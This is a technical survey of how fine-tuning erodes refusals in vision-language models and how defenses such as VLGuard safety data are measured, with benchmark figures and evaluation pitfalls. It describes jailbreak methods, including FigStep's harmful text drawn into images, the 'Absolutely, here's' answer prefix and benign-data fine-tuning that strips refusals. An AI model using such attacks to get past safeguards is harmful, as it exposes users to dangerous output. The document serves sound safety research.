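# Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods for vision-language models

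## How fine-tuning weakens a vision-language model's refusals

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Businesses use VLMs to read invoices, describe products or answer questions about scans, and many fine-tune a VLM for the task by continuing its training on their own examples. Before release, developers usually train a VLM to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, a step called safety alignment. Later fine-tuning often weakens those refusals, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods try to prevent or repair this loss while keeping most of the visual skill the business wanted. Some change the training data, some restrict which weights training can update, and others edit the weights after fine-tuning.

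### What a VLM consists of, and what training changes

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A projector, a much smaller network, maps those vectors into the space that the language backbone uses for word vectors. The backbone, an ordinary large language model (LLM), then produces the answer.

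The backbone represents each token of text, roughly a word or part of a word, as a vector. If the projector produces m vectors for the image and the prompt has n tokens, the backbone receives one sequence of m + n vectors and predicts the answer token by token. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, works this way. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, report that its encoder, a 400-million-parameter network called SigLIP, takes images at 896 × 896 pixels and compresses each into 256 vectors, which the backbone treats as part of its input text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, mention another design, cross-attention, in which one stream of vectors draws information from another.

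Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the target answer y for each image and prompt more probable. It does this by lowering the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. This loss measures refusal behavior only if some of the target answers are refusals, and a customer's collection of labeled invoices, for example, contains none.

In full fine-tuning every weight in the chosen parts of the model can move. Those parts are usually the projector and the backbone: *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a frozen vision encoder as current practice. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the cheaper alternative. It leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns an addition to it, so that the tuned matrix is

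W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α is a fixed scale. The number r is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, all of which full fine-tuning can change; LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers for it at rank 8 and about a million at rank 128. The difference W − W₀ is the update. It has the same shape as W₀, so the customer can add it in permanently after training, and the result looks like any other set of weights.

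Studies that use LoRA don't all change the same parts of a VLM. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) applied it at rank 128 to the language backbone only, while Gulati and Raval applied it to the linear layers of both the vision and language components. Training a small number of parameters can still change behavior substantially. Gulati and Raval trained on deliberately harmful data and found substantial misbehavior on unrelated image questions even at rank 8, and more at higher ranks.

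### Building a VLM and tuning it later

The literature uses "fine-tuning" for two stages of training that a customer needs to distinguish. In the first, a developer builds a VLM by training an LLM that already refuses harmful requests, together with a projector, on images and text. In the second, a customer trains the finished VLM on a task. By then, the VLM may have had its own safety alignment that included images.

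Building a vision-language model (VLM) and fine-tuning it later put different refusals at risk. During building, the refusals at risk are those the language-model backbone learned from text alone. The backbone has never received an image, so there is no baseline for how often it refused harmful requests that include one. When a customer later fine-tunes the VLM, it can lose refusals that the developer taught with images, and the same image-text requests can be tested before and after.

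Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, similarly distinguish visual tuning before safety alignment from visual tuning after it. They point out that earlier work on teaching a VLM one visual task after another mostly used models that had not been safety-aligned. The best-controlled evidence on harmless data also comes from building a VLM. It is relevant to customers because building a VLM and fine-tuning a finished one both train the backbone on image-text examples that rarely call for a refusal, but its numbers don't apply directly to customers' fine-tuning.

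### What happened to early models during building

Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, with Vicuna, the LLM that serves as its backbone. They gave both models the same written requests and no image, so any difference had to come from the training that turned Vicuna into LLaVA-1.5. They measured attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse or answers harmfully. A lower ASR is safer. In this study, an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

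On the unsafe questions of XSTest, which also contains harmless questions with alarming words, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna had an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.5%, while LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna, had 26.5%. The rise was much smaller on the blunt instructions of AdvBench, from 3.28% to 6.45%. Adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's" raised LLaVA's ASR to 78.27%, but Vicuna's was already 69.42% under the same condition, so Vicuna had weak protection to start with. MiniGPT-v2 may be a more telling case because it is built on the better-guarded Llama 2 Chat, and its AdvBench ASR still rose from 0% to 19.04%.

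Zong and colleagues checked LLaVA's training set with Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, which flagged 247 samples. These samples included explicit sexual material, abuse of religions and prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The true number is probably higher, since the classifier misses some harmful content. The team removed the flagged samples and trained the models again.

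Cleaning the data is worth doing, but it only partly restored the backbone's safety. For the fully tuned 7B model, ASR on the unsafe XSTest questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, reversing about a quarter of the increase since Vicuna. The 13B model recovered more, with its ASR falling to 6.5% after having risen from 5.5% to 10%. It is unclear whether harmless data caused the remaining damage, because the classifier may have missed some harmful samples.

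In the same retraining, the 7B LoRA version was less safe than the fully tuned one on the original data, at 31% against 26.5% on the unsafe XSTest questions. On the cleaned data, the two were about level. It is therefore a poor safety argument to say that LoRA "changes less". Zong and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones.

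Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the LLaVA data more strictly. They ran a newer version of Llama Guard over every question and answer and a detector for not-safe-for-work pictures over every image, and dropped any example that either tool flagged. They then built a VLM from Llama 2 Chat 7B using the remaining data. Average ASR on written requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, where ASR rose from 10.9% to 58.1%; on SorryBench, the other benchmark, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

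The finished VLM had an ASR of 96.2% on harmful requests with images. This figure has no baseline because Llama 2 Chat cannot take images, so it does not show a further drop in safety, though it often appears beside the other two figures as if it did.

Leftover harmful text is a weak explanation for these results, because Llama Guard both filtered the text and judged the answers in the safety tests, using much the same idea of harm each time. The image filter covered a narrower range of harmful content. Part of what the training removed was over-refusal, since Llama 2 Chat had refused 68% of the harmless questions in XSTest and the VLM refused 19.6%. General language skills barely changed, so a customer who checks only task scores would not notice the weakened refusals.

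### Later tuning, and newer models

These earlier results come from 2023 models that had never learned to refuse requests accompanied by an image. Wang and colleagues tested a situation closer to a customer's. They took a LLaVA-1.5-7B that had been through only the first stage of its visual training and safety-aligned it with two multimodal datasets, one of which was Zong and colleagues' VLGuard. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on six harmless tasks in a row, including driving scenes, photo captions, financial images and science questions. The average attack success rate over three safety tests rose from 2.86% to 42.56%.

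ASR rose far more when a harmful instruction came with a harmless image (from 0.18% to 76.88%) than when the image itself was harmful (from 2.04% to 25.34%). A single small fine-tuning job on a finished model would probably weaken refusals less, because this model had skipped ordinary visual instruction training, had almost everything to learn, and went through six rounds of fine-tuning. Still, Wang and colleagues started with a VLM that did refuse harmful requests with images, and fine-tuning it on harmless tasks removed about two fifths of those refusals on average.

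The best comparison for models from 2024 and 2025 comes from reasoning tuning, which trains a finished VLM to write out long chains of thought before it answers. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares seven such models with the VLMs they were tuned from. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent, before and after tuning. FigStep writes the harmful request into the image as text, while the other two benchmarks pair attack prompts with images.

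| Starting VLM and tuned version | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreaKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, LLaVA-CoT | 55.8 → 84.8 | 38.5 → 72.3 | 5.7 → 33.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Mulberry | 55.8 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 64.7 | 5.7 → 13.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, LlamaV-o1 | 55.8 → 59.4 | 38.5 → 53.9 | 5.7 → 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, R1-Onevision | 67.2 → 72.2 | 66.5 → 79.6 | 12.5 → 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, LMM-R1 | 66.3 → 69.8 | 66.2 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 18.2 |
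| Kimi-VL, Kimi-VL-Thinking | 80.4 → 87.0 | 47.7 → 61.5 | 22.5 → 33.9 |
| InternVL2.5 8B, MM-Eureka | 71.4 → 72.2 | 59.6 → 60.1 | 15.0 → 11.8 |

The average rise is 11.5 points, but the variation between models matters more. LLaVA-CoT got worse by roughly 30 points on every test, while MM-Eureka hardly changed and even improved on one. Several of the starting models rarely refused even before tuning; Qwen2.5-VL 7B already failed on two thirds of FigStep. The results also depend on the test. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared R1-Onevision with Qwen2.5-VL on another benchmark, Hades, and found a rise from 19.13% to 69.07%, whereas the same model's rise on FigStep was 5 points. Unlike Lee and colleagues' work, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of harmless data, because reasoning tuning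 also changes how the model composes its answers.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety in text and audio models. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tuned a small text model on school mathematics problems after ordinary safety training, and its average attack success rate rose by 11.58 points. The rise was only 5 points for a version that had first learned from a teacher model with safety built into its pretraining. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that tuning on harmless recordings raised the attack success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The experimenters had filtered those recordings by proximity, so the figure is nearer to a worst case than to an average.

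Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but not always. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, tuned a text model only on movie-review sentiment and saw little change in how often it gave harmful answers. They had picked a low learning rate (the size of each training step) partly because it kept this change small. How much a customer's fine-tuning weakens refusals therefore depends on the task and the settings, so a figure from someone else's model is a reason for customers to test their own.

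### Why refusals weaken

One explanation concerns the middle layers of the backbone. Earlier work on text models had identified "safety layers" that matter for recognizing and declining malicious requests, in this case layers 6 to 14. Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to Llama 2 Chat and to the VLM they had built from it, then compared the two models' internal vectors at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity stayed near 1 in the earliest layers but fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers.

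This alone is weak evidence, because a change in an early layer affects all later ones and the safety layers were not the ones that differed most. Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence by freezing the safety layers during training. The model then responded less harmfully to text requests, while freezing the upper layers, which had differed more, helped less. Freezing the safety layers brought only a modest gain on requests with images. Changes in these layers therefore seem to explain part of the loss of safety on text requests, but much less of the loss on requests with images.

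A simpler explanation is that the training set teaches the model to comply. Nearly every example in ordinary visual data pairs a request with a helpful answer. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) calls the result "compliance bias" and finds that including refusals in the training set matters more than whether its content concerns safety. The early comparisons fit this explanation well. LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with Vicuna's 74%, so it had become more willing to answer everything, dangerous or not. In Wang and colleagues' results, which also fit, refusal collapsed most when a harmful instruction came with a harmless image. The six tasks had taught the model to answer instructions paired with harmless images. The explanation has limits, because training on refusals in the 2025 study did little for text-only requests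 and hurt the model's image descriptions.

The remaining possible explanation is that safety training on text never covered what the backbone receives when an image is present, which would weaken refusals even if the customer's training left the weights unchanged. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 1,110 harmful requests that a model could answer without the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of them with the original image, 56.87% with a blank image, and 1.91% with the text alone. The weights were the same each time, so the presence of image vectors was enough to remove most refusals.

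Liu and colleagues also showed that the model's internal vectors for inputs with an image form a separate cluster from those for text alone. They estimated the shift as h(text) − h(text with an empty image), where h is the model's internal state, and used it to move the state for the real input back toward the text cluster. Unsafe answers on the original images fell from 61.53% to 3.15%, while the score on a science quiz fell by about two points. This is fairly strong evidence that the shift weakens refusals in LLaVA. Adding an image made less difference when the text itself was a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals (21.52% of answers were unsafe with an image and 12.73% without).

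In newer models, images are no longer always more vulnerable to attack than text. When Lou and colleagues replaced images with captions, the attack success rate on JailBreaKV fell from 12.5% to 6.79% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, as the coverage account predicts, but rose from 5.71% to 44.29% for Llama 3.2 Vision. There are other gaps in coverage. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes a consistent failure of safety training to carry over between text and images, and *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a similar failure between kinds of answer. Five VLMs, two of them closed, refused harmful requests to locate something in an image less often than harmful questions about it, by 31 to 59 percentage points on average. A VLM may therefore have weak refusals for location requests even before a customer fine-tunes it to find objects.

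These causes can act together, and their relative importance probably differs between the two events. Missing coverage explains much of the danger in a newly built VLM. But the aligned model of Wang and colleagues had already learned to refuse requests with images, and it refused them much less often after later training. Missing coverage alone cannot explain that drop, so the later training must have changed something in the model.

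Fine-tuning may not erase much of a model's refusal behavior. Ghosal and colleagues used a separate safety model to monitor R1-Onevision's reasoning and insert "Wait, think safely" when a step looked dangerous. Intervening in the first one to three steps was typically enough, and the attack success rate on Hades fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Sampling up to 20 alternative steps without that phrase did not get the model past the safety threshold. The refusal behavior apparently remained but almost never appeared on its own, which gives some hope that modest repairs can restore it.

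### Who can impose a defense

In fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains and serves the model. Huang and colleagues described this arrangement for text models, and it applies unchanged to VLMs. The customer does not control the training algorithm or its settings, but the provider can filter or add data, choose the learning rate, restrict the update, and test the model before serving it. A defense that the provider builds into this process covers every customer, including those who don't know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

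Filtering uploads, the most obvious step, is not enough on its own. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless samples can badly weaken a text model's safety, and such samples contain nothing for toxicity filters to detect. Repeating the full safety alignment after every fine-tuning job would be thorough, but Huang and colleagues say providers usually don't do this because of the cost per request and the risk of degrading the skill the customer paid for.

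A developer can make a model's alignment more robust before release, as Shang and colleagues try to do, but cannot force a customer who holds the weights to use a safe fine-tuning method. The customer has to choose one, pay for it, and accept any loss in task performance. The customer may also lack the developer's safety data. Wang and colleagues work around this by showing the aligned model a few harmful image-instruction pairs before tuning and saving its refusals as examples. Eight pairs were enough for their method.

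An untouched copy of the starting weights is also useful, because several methods for repairing a finished model need the difference between the starting and tuned weights. An outside reviewer with only the tuned model can test how it behaves but cannot tell how much of its safety the tuning removed.

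## Measuring safety and visual skill before and after training

Finding out what a defense did takes three models. The starting model is the VLM before the customer's training. The undefended model is the same VLM after ordinary fine-tuning on the customer's data. The defended model has had the same fine-tuning with the defense added. An evaluator tests them in that order, with the same prompts, settings and scoring, and then subtracts:

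- harm from training = ASR of the undefended model − ASR of the starting model
- benefit of the defense = ASR of the undefended model − ASR of the defended model
- cost of the defense = task accuracy of the undefended model − task accuracy of the defended model

Evaluations should include a model fine-tuned without the defense, even if nobody plans to deploy it, because it shows how much of the training gain the defense gives up. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA on text models with SafeLoRA, a defense that edits the LoRA update after training. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B started at 45.9% accuracy with 5.1% harmful answers, and the safest SafeLoRA version improved on both, with 49.7% accuracy and 2.5% harmful answers. However, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with 6.9%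 harmful answers, so the defense gave up about 19 of the 22.5 points that training had gained. A SafeLoRA version chosen for accuracy kept nearly all of those points, reaching 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers.

Omitting the undefended model from the comparison can also make a defense's safety benefit look larger than it is. Qwen 3 4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 6.6% after mathematics training with SafeLoRA. Ordinary LoRA alone lowered it to 8.5%, so SafeLoRA accounts for about 2 points of the 20-point drop.

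Measuring the starting model is just as necessary. Without its attack success rate (ASR), readers can't tell whether a defended model with an ASR of 20% has recovered all of its original safety or only a small part of what it lost.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Small differences in settings can change results more than a defense does. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) began each request with a sentence telling the model to refuse harmful questions, and the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 77% to 16%. If one run includes a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and another doesn't, the resulting difference could be mistaken for the effect of a defense. System prompts can also change over-refusal. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of harmless prompts with its original system prompt and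 14% without it.

The ASR also depends on the number of tries per prompt. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, it works at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 20% chance per try becomes 67% over five. Real tries on the same prompt are less independent, but the effect is still large. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as successful if any of five tries works, and for two of the models tested, the ASR rose from about 60% with one try to above 80% with three. These figures are not comparable with those of Zong and colleagues, who took one answer per prompt at temperature 0, which removes random variation from the output.

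The evaluator also has to decide which saved version of each model to test, because a defense will look better than it is if it is compared with a badly chosen undefended model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the training data and fell later, while task accuracy kept rising. They argue for choosing training settings by accuracy on the customer's task, as a customer would.

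### Three rates that are easy to misread

ASR covers only harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples of the customer's task that were not in the training data.

Papers use these names loosely. Liu and colleagues define "refusal rate" as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so higher is better. Lee and colleagues use the same term for refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better. Zong and colleagues report results on XSTest's harmless questions under the heading "ASR", but those numbers are the share of questions answered, so higher is better.

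### What the main tests contain

To build FigStep, Gong and colleagues rewrote 500 harmful questions on ten topics as list titles and drew each title in an image above three empty numbered lines. The accompanying text is a harmless request to fill in the list. On a subset of 50 questions, the attack succeeded against LLaVA-1.5-13B 92% of the time, compared with 60% when the model received the same words as text. Fine-tuning a VLM to read invoices trains the same skill that this attack relies on, so FigStep is a sensible test for document tasks.

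MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Liu and colleagues moved the dangerous phrase from each question into three versions of an image (a generated picture, the written words, and both together), which gives 5,040 image-text pairs. In the five scenarios on political topics or legal, financial and health advice, an answer can count as unsafe merely because it expresses an opinion or lacks a disclaimer. With the combined images, LLaVA-1.5-7B has an average ASR of 72%, but the rate is 56% on the eight scenarios about outright harm and 99% on the other five. A bank that tunes a VLM to discuss savings products would want those two figures separately.

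*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of 167 cases written by people and 102 written with AI help. In each case, the image and the text are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as a question about flying a kite paired with a picture of power lines. To pass, a model has to work out what would happen if the user followed its advice, rather than just spot an alarming word. The best of 15 models, GPT-4V, gave safe answers only 53% of the time. SIUO also has an "effective rate", because a bare refusal is little use to someone about to do something dangerous.

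The test set of VLGuard, the safety dataset from Zong and colleagues, has 558 harmless and 442 harmful images. Each harmless image comes with one harmless instruction (the Safe-Safe subset) and one harmful instruction (Safe-Unsafe), and each harmful image comes with a single instruction (Unsafe). Using the same image with both kinds of instruction reveals whether a model refuses because of the image alone. On Safe-Safe, Zong and colleagues had GPT-4V compare each answer with one GPT-4V had written earlier, and scored the tested model by the share of comparisons it won. The training and test images come from the same five collections, so a model trained on VLGuard for safety should also be tested on data from other sources.

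XSTest has 250 harmless text prompts for measuring over-refusal, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, which identify models that answer everything. Because XSTest has no images, it cannot show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests that include pictures of knives or medicine. *MOSSBench* (2024) tests for this with 300 harmless requests whose images may set off a refusal.

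Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Helpers Become Hazards* that small, hand-written tests can make a defense look better than it is. Their benchmark, SaLAD, has 2,013 everyday image-text cases, some dangerous and some harmless, and gives no credit for refusing either kind. Defenses that substantially raised scores on SIUO raised them only a little on SaLAD.

For visual skill, the most important test is the customer's own task. General benchmarks show whether the model has lost other abilities. ScienceQA has multiple-choice school science questions, VizWiz has questions from blind people about their own photos, and MMBench, MME and SEED-Bench cover a range of visual abilities. These scores also need to be read separately, because an average can hide a large drop on one benchmark. When Lee and colleagues ran safety training after a VLM's visual training, its MMBench score fell from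 65.3 to 60.1 and its SEED-Bench score from 67.1 to 64.3, but its MME score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would score far above 2, so the model had probably begun refusing or stopped answering in the expected form, rather than lost its visual ability.

### How judges err

String matching, which searches answers for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it counts every other answer as a successful attack, including gibberish, a plain description of the picture and a refusal phrased in a way that isn't on the list. Fine-tuning can change a model's wording, so a list that catches the starting model's refusals may miss those of the tuned model.

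The opposite error occurs when a model apologizes and then helps anyway. Vishnubhotla and colleagues give an example in which an untuned Llama model declined to explain how to destroy evidence of a killing, then offered cleaning tips. String matching would score that as a refusal. On harmless prompts, counting such mixed answers as refusals can double the measured over-refusal rate. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 14% of XSTest's harmless questions and partly refused another 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues labeled every answer by hand for this reason.

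A classifier judge such as Llama Guard can recognize a refusal in any wording, but it can also miss harmful responses. When LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote a fake product review on request, Llama Guard labeled the review safe. The choice of judge can change a conclusion. When measured by string matching, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on XSTest's 200 unsafe questions fell from 26.5% to 4% after Zong and colleagues mixed safety data into its training. When measured by Llama Guard, it fell from 11% to 8%, a difference of six answers.

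General-purpose models can also act as judges if they receive the image and written instructions. SIUO requires the image because a judge that reads only the text would miss what makes the request dangerous. GPT-4V agreed with people on about 82% of SIUO's safety labels. For SaLAD, Lou and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched human labels 94% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 83%, so newer models are not necessarily better judges.

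A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be the true ASR, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured ASR is then

s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the judge detects 80% of successful attacks (s) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f). A true ASR of 40% is then measured as 35%, and a true ASR of 2% as 6.5%, more than three times its real value. If s and f are the same for both models, the measured difference in ASR is s − f = 75% of the true difference. If fine-tuning changes the style of the answers, s and f will probably change too, and the difference can't be corrected without checking answers by hand. It is therefore worth having people read a random sample of answers from each of the three models without knowing which model wrote them.

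### Why a broken model can look safe

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Qwen 3 4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. The tuned model often answered safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard classified many of those replies as unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers was 48.7%, against 27.0% for the starting model. A human reader would count a lone "C" as safe because it doesn't help anyone do harm, while string matching would count it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The same broken model could therefore score close to 0% or close to 100% depending on the scoring method, and neither figure would measure its safety alignment.

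Earlier VLM studies had found models that seemed safe because they answered poorly. In tests by Gong and colleagues, CogVLM gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of plain text questions, the best result of six models. But when the researchers read its answers, they found that most were meaningless. The model often replied that the image did not contain the information, although there was no image. When the same questions were presented through FigStep, the ASR was 87%. Liu and colleagues also report models that seemed safe because they misread the words in an image or described the picture instead of following the instruction.

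Fine-tuning can make a VLM look safer than it is. If training damages the model's ability to read text in images, its ASR on FigStep will fall even though it is just as willing to help with harmful requests. A simple control is to put harmless instructions in FigStep's format and check that the model still follows them.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' remedy is to report safety together with capability. They report task accuracy beside the rate of harmful answers, and they measure the perplexity of the answers to safety questions, meaning how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity can indicate garbled answers, but it doesn't detect fluent answers to the wrong question, so it is useful to count incoherent or off-topic answers as well. For models tuned to give very short outputs, the researchers suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the task,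 for example as multiple choice.

Their experiments cover only text models of up to 8 billion parameters. The argument probably applies at least as strongly to VLMs, since customers often train these to return a label, a number, or a yes or no. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *MME-Safety*, assessing 17 VLMs on whether a response is reliable at all, as well as how much risk it carries and how coherent the model's defensive behavior is.

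### A worked example

The figures below are invented for an example in which a customer tunes a VLM to sort product photos and then tries a defense based on safety data. The evaluator takes one answer per prompt, and the MM-SafetyBench row uses the combined images from the eight scenarios about outright harm.

| Measure (number of prompts) | Starting | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, ASR (500) | 30% | 62% | 4% |
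| MM-SafetyBench, ASR (972) | 20% | 38% | 10% |
| SIUO, ASR (167) | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Average of the three ASRs | 35% | 53% | 24% |
| Incoherent answers on those tests | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused (250) | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| MOSSBench, harmless prompts refused (300) | 10% | 6% | 34% |
| Product photos, accuracy (1,000) | 61% | 88% | 85% |
| General visual benchmark, accuracy (2,000) | 65% | 63% | 62% |

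The defense cut average ASR from 53% to 24%, well below the starting model's, and lowered task accuracy by 3 points. A vendor could truthfully report those results without mentioning that the defended model refuses about a third of harmless requests, compared with about one in twenty without the defense. This barely shows up in the product-photo test because requests to sort photos rarely look dangerous, but the customer's users will notice if they also ask ordinary questions. The same pattern occurs in real models, though its size varies. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that training on VLGuard made InternVL2-8B noticeably less helpful but left LLaVA-1.5-7B's helpfulness intact.

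Nearly all of the improvement in the average came from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The defended model is about as bad as before at noticing danger in SIUO's harmless-looking requests. The average also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Pooling all 1,639 prompts gives the defended model an ASR of 13% instead of 24%, because SIUO contributes so few of them.

A usable report on this defense would give every row of the table except the average, for all three models, with the number of prompts. It would also name the judge and state the system prompt, the temperature and the number of tries. It would include the share of incoherent answers because, at 3%, that share is too low to explain the fall in attack success rate (ASR).

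Each rate also needs a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The defended model's 30% on XSTest has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the rise from 4% is real. On SIUO the margin is more than 7 points, and the change from 60% to 58% could easily be chance. Since both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting the answers that changed. Suppose the defense fixed 15 of the undefended model's SIUO failures and introduced 12 new ones. The net gain is 3 answers out of 167, or 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +8.

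The formula fails when no attacks succeed, a common result for defended models on FigStep. The true ASR could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 500 attempts and 6% for 50. The three images for each MM-SafetyBench question are not independent, so the full set of 5,040 pairs should be treated as closer to 1,680 observations when calculating a margin.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds can produce models that differ in safety, and testing more prompts will not reveal this variation. If the budget allows, the evaluator should train the undefended and defended models several times each and report the spread. If a defense's benefit is smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs, the results do not yet show that it works.

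## Mixing multimodal safety examples into the training data

A customer's training set usually contains no refusals, so the most direct defense is to add safety data, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers. The model trains on these examples exactly as it does on the customer's own, so neither the loss nor the software has to change. For VLMs, researchers still often use VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues released in 2024. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday multi-turn conversations, uses VLGuard as a baseline on Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model than the ones VLGuard was made for.

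### What VLGuard contains

VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images. There are 900 photos from a dataset about privacy, 500 hateful memes, 300 pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, 200 misleading advertisements and 100 political memes. Zong and colleagues gave the images to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, with a single prompt that set out this procedure:

1. Decide whether the image is harmful.
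2. If it is, assign it to a category (privacy, risky behavior, deception or discrimination), write an instruction about it, then refuse that instruction and explain why.
3. If it is harmless, write two requests. One is an ordinary question about the picture, with an answer. The other asks for something that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, with a refusal and an explanation.

A photo of a woman watching a musician appears with two questions, an ordinary one about what her expression suggests and a forbidden one asking for personal details about the people shown. Since the image is the same, the model has to read the request to know whether to refuse.

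Each image has one refusal, and each harmless image also has an ordinary answer, which gives 2,000 refusals and roughly 1,000 ordinary answers, or about 3,000 pairs. The paper's text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images, but one of its tables reverses these numbers. The table is probably right, because its subcategories add up to 1,023 harmful images. The discrepancy changes the total by fewer than 50 pairs.

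### The mixed and post-hoc recipes

In mixed safety fine-tuning, the safety data goes into the main training run. Zong and colleagues did this while building LLaVA-1.5:

1. Add all the VLGuard pairs to the image-text instructions that LLaVA-1.5 normally learns from, about 665,000 examples.
2. Train on the combined set with LLaVA's published settings.

They put the safety data at 0.3% of the total, which matches the 2,000 images. Counted by pairs, it is about 0.45%.

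Post-hoc safety fine-tuning is a short extra round on a finished model:

1. Draw 5,000 ordinary examples at random from the model's original training data.
2. Combine them with the 3,000 VLGuard pairs.
3. Go through the 8,000 examples three times in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 1e-5 for full fine-tuning or 2e-4 for LoRA.

This comes to fewer than 200 training steps. For the 7B model, full fine-tuning took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

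Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, the model answers far fewer harmless questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B originally answered 91.2% of those in XSTest. After training on VLGuard alone it answered 41.6%, and with the ordinary examples included, 80.8%. Ordinary text examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, worked just as well (81.1%), so customers who can't get the model's original data can use those instead. The model's average on ScienceQA and VizWiz barely changed even with VLGuard alone, from 61.4 to 61.6, so someone checking only visual skill would have missed the problem.

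Neither recipe involved a customer's task. The natural way to adapt mixed training is to add the safety pairs to the customer's dataset. A post-hoc round after the customer's training could undo some of what the model has just learned. It seems sensible to draw part of that round's ordinary data from the customer's examples, though Zong and colleagues did not test this.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

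These are the results for the 7B model with full fine-tuning, in percent. All rows except the last are ASR.

| Test | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard, harmful request with harmless image | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 26.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| AdvBench, plain | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| AdvBench, told to begin "Absolutely, here's" | 78.3 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
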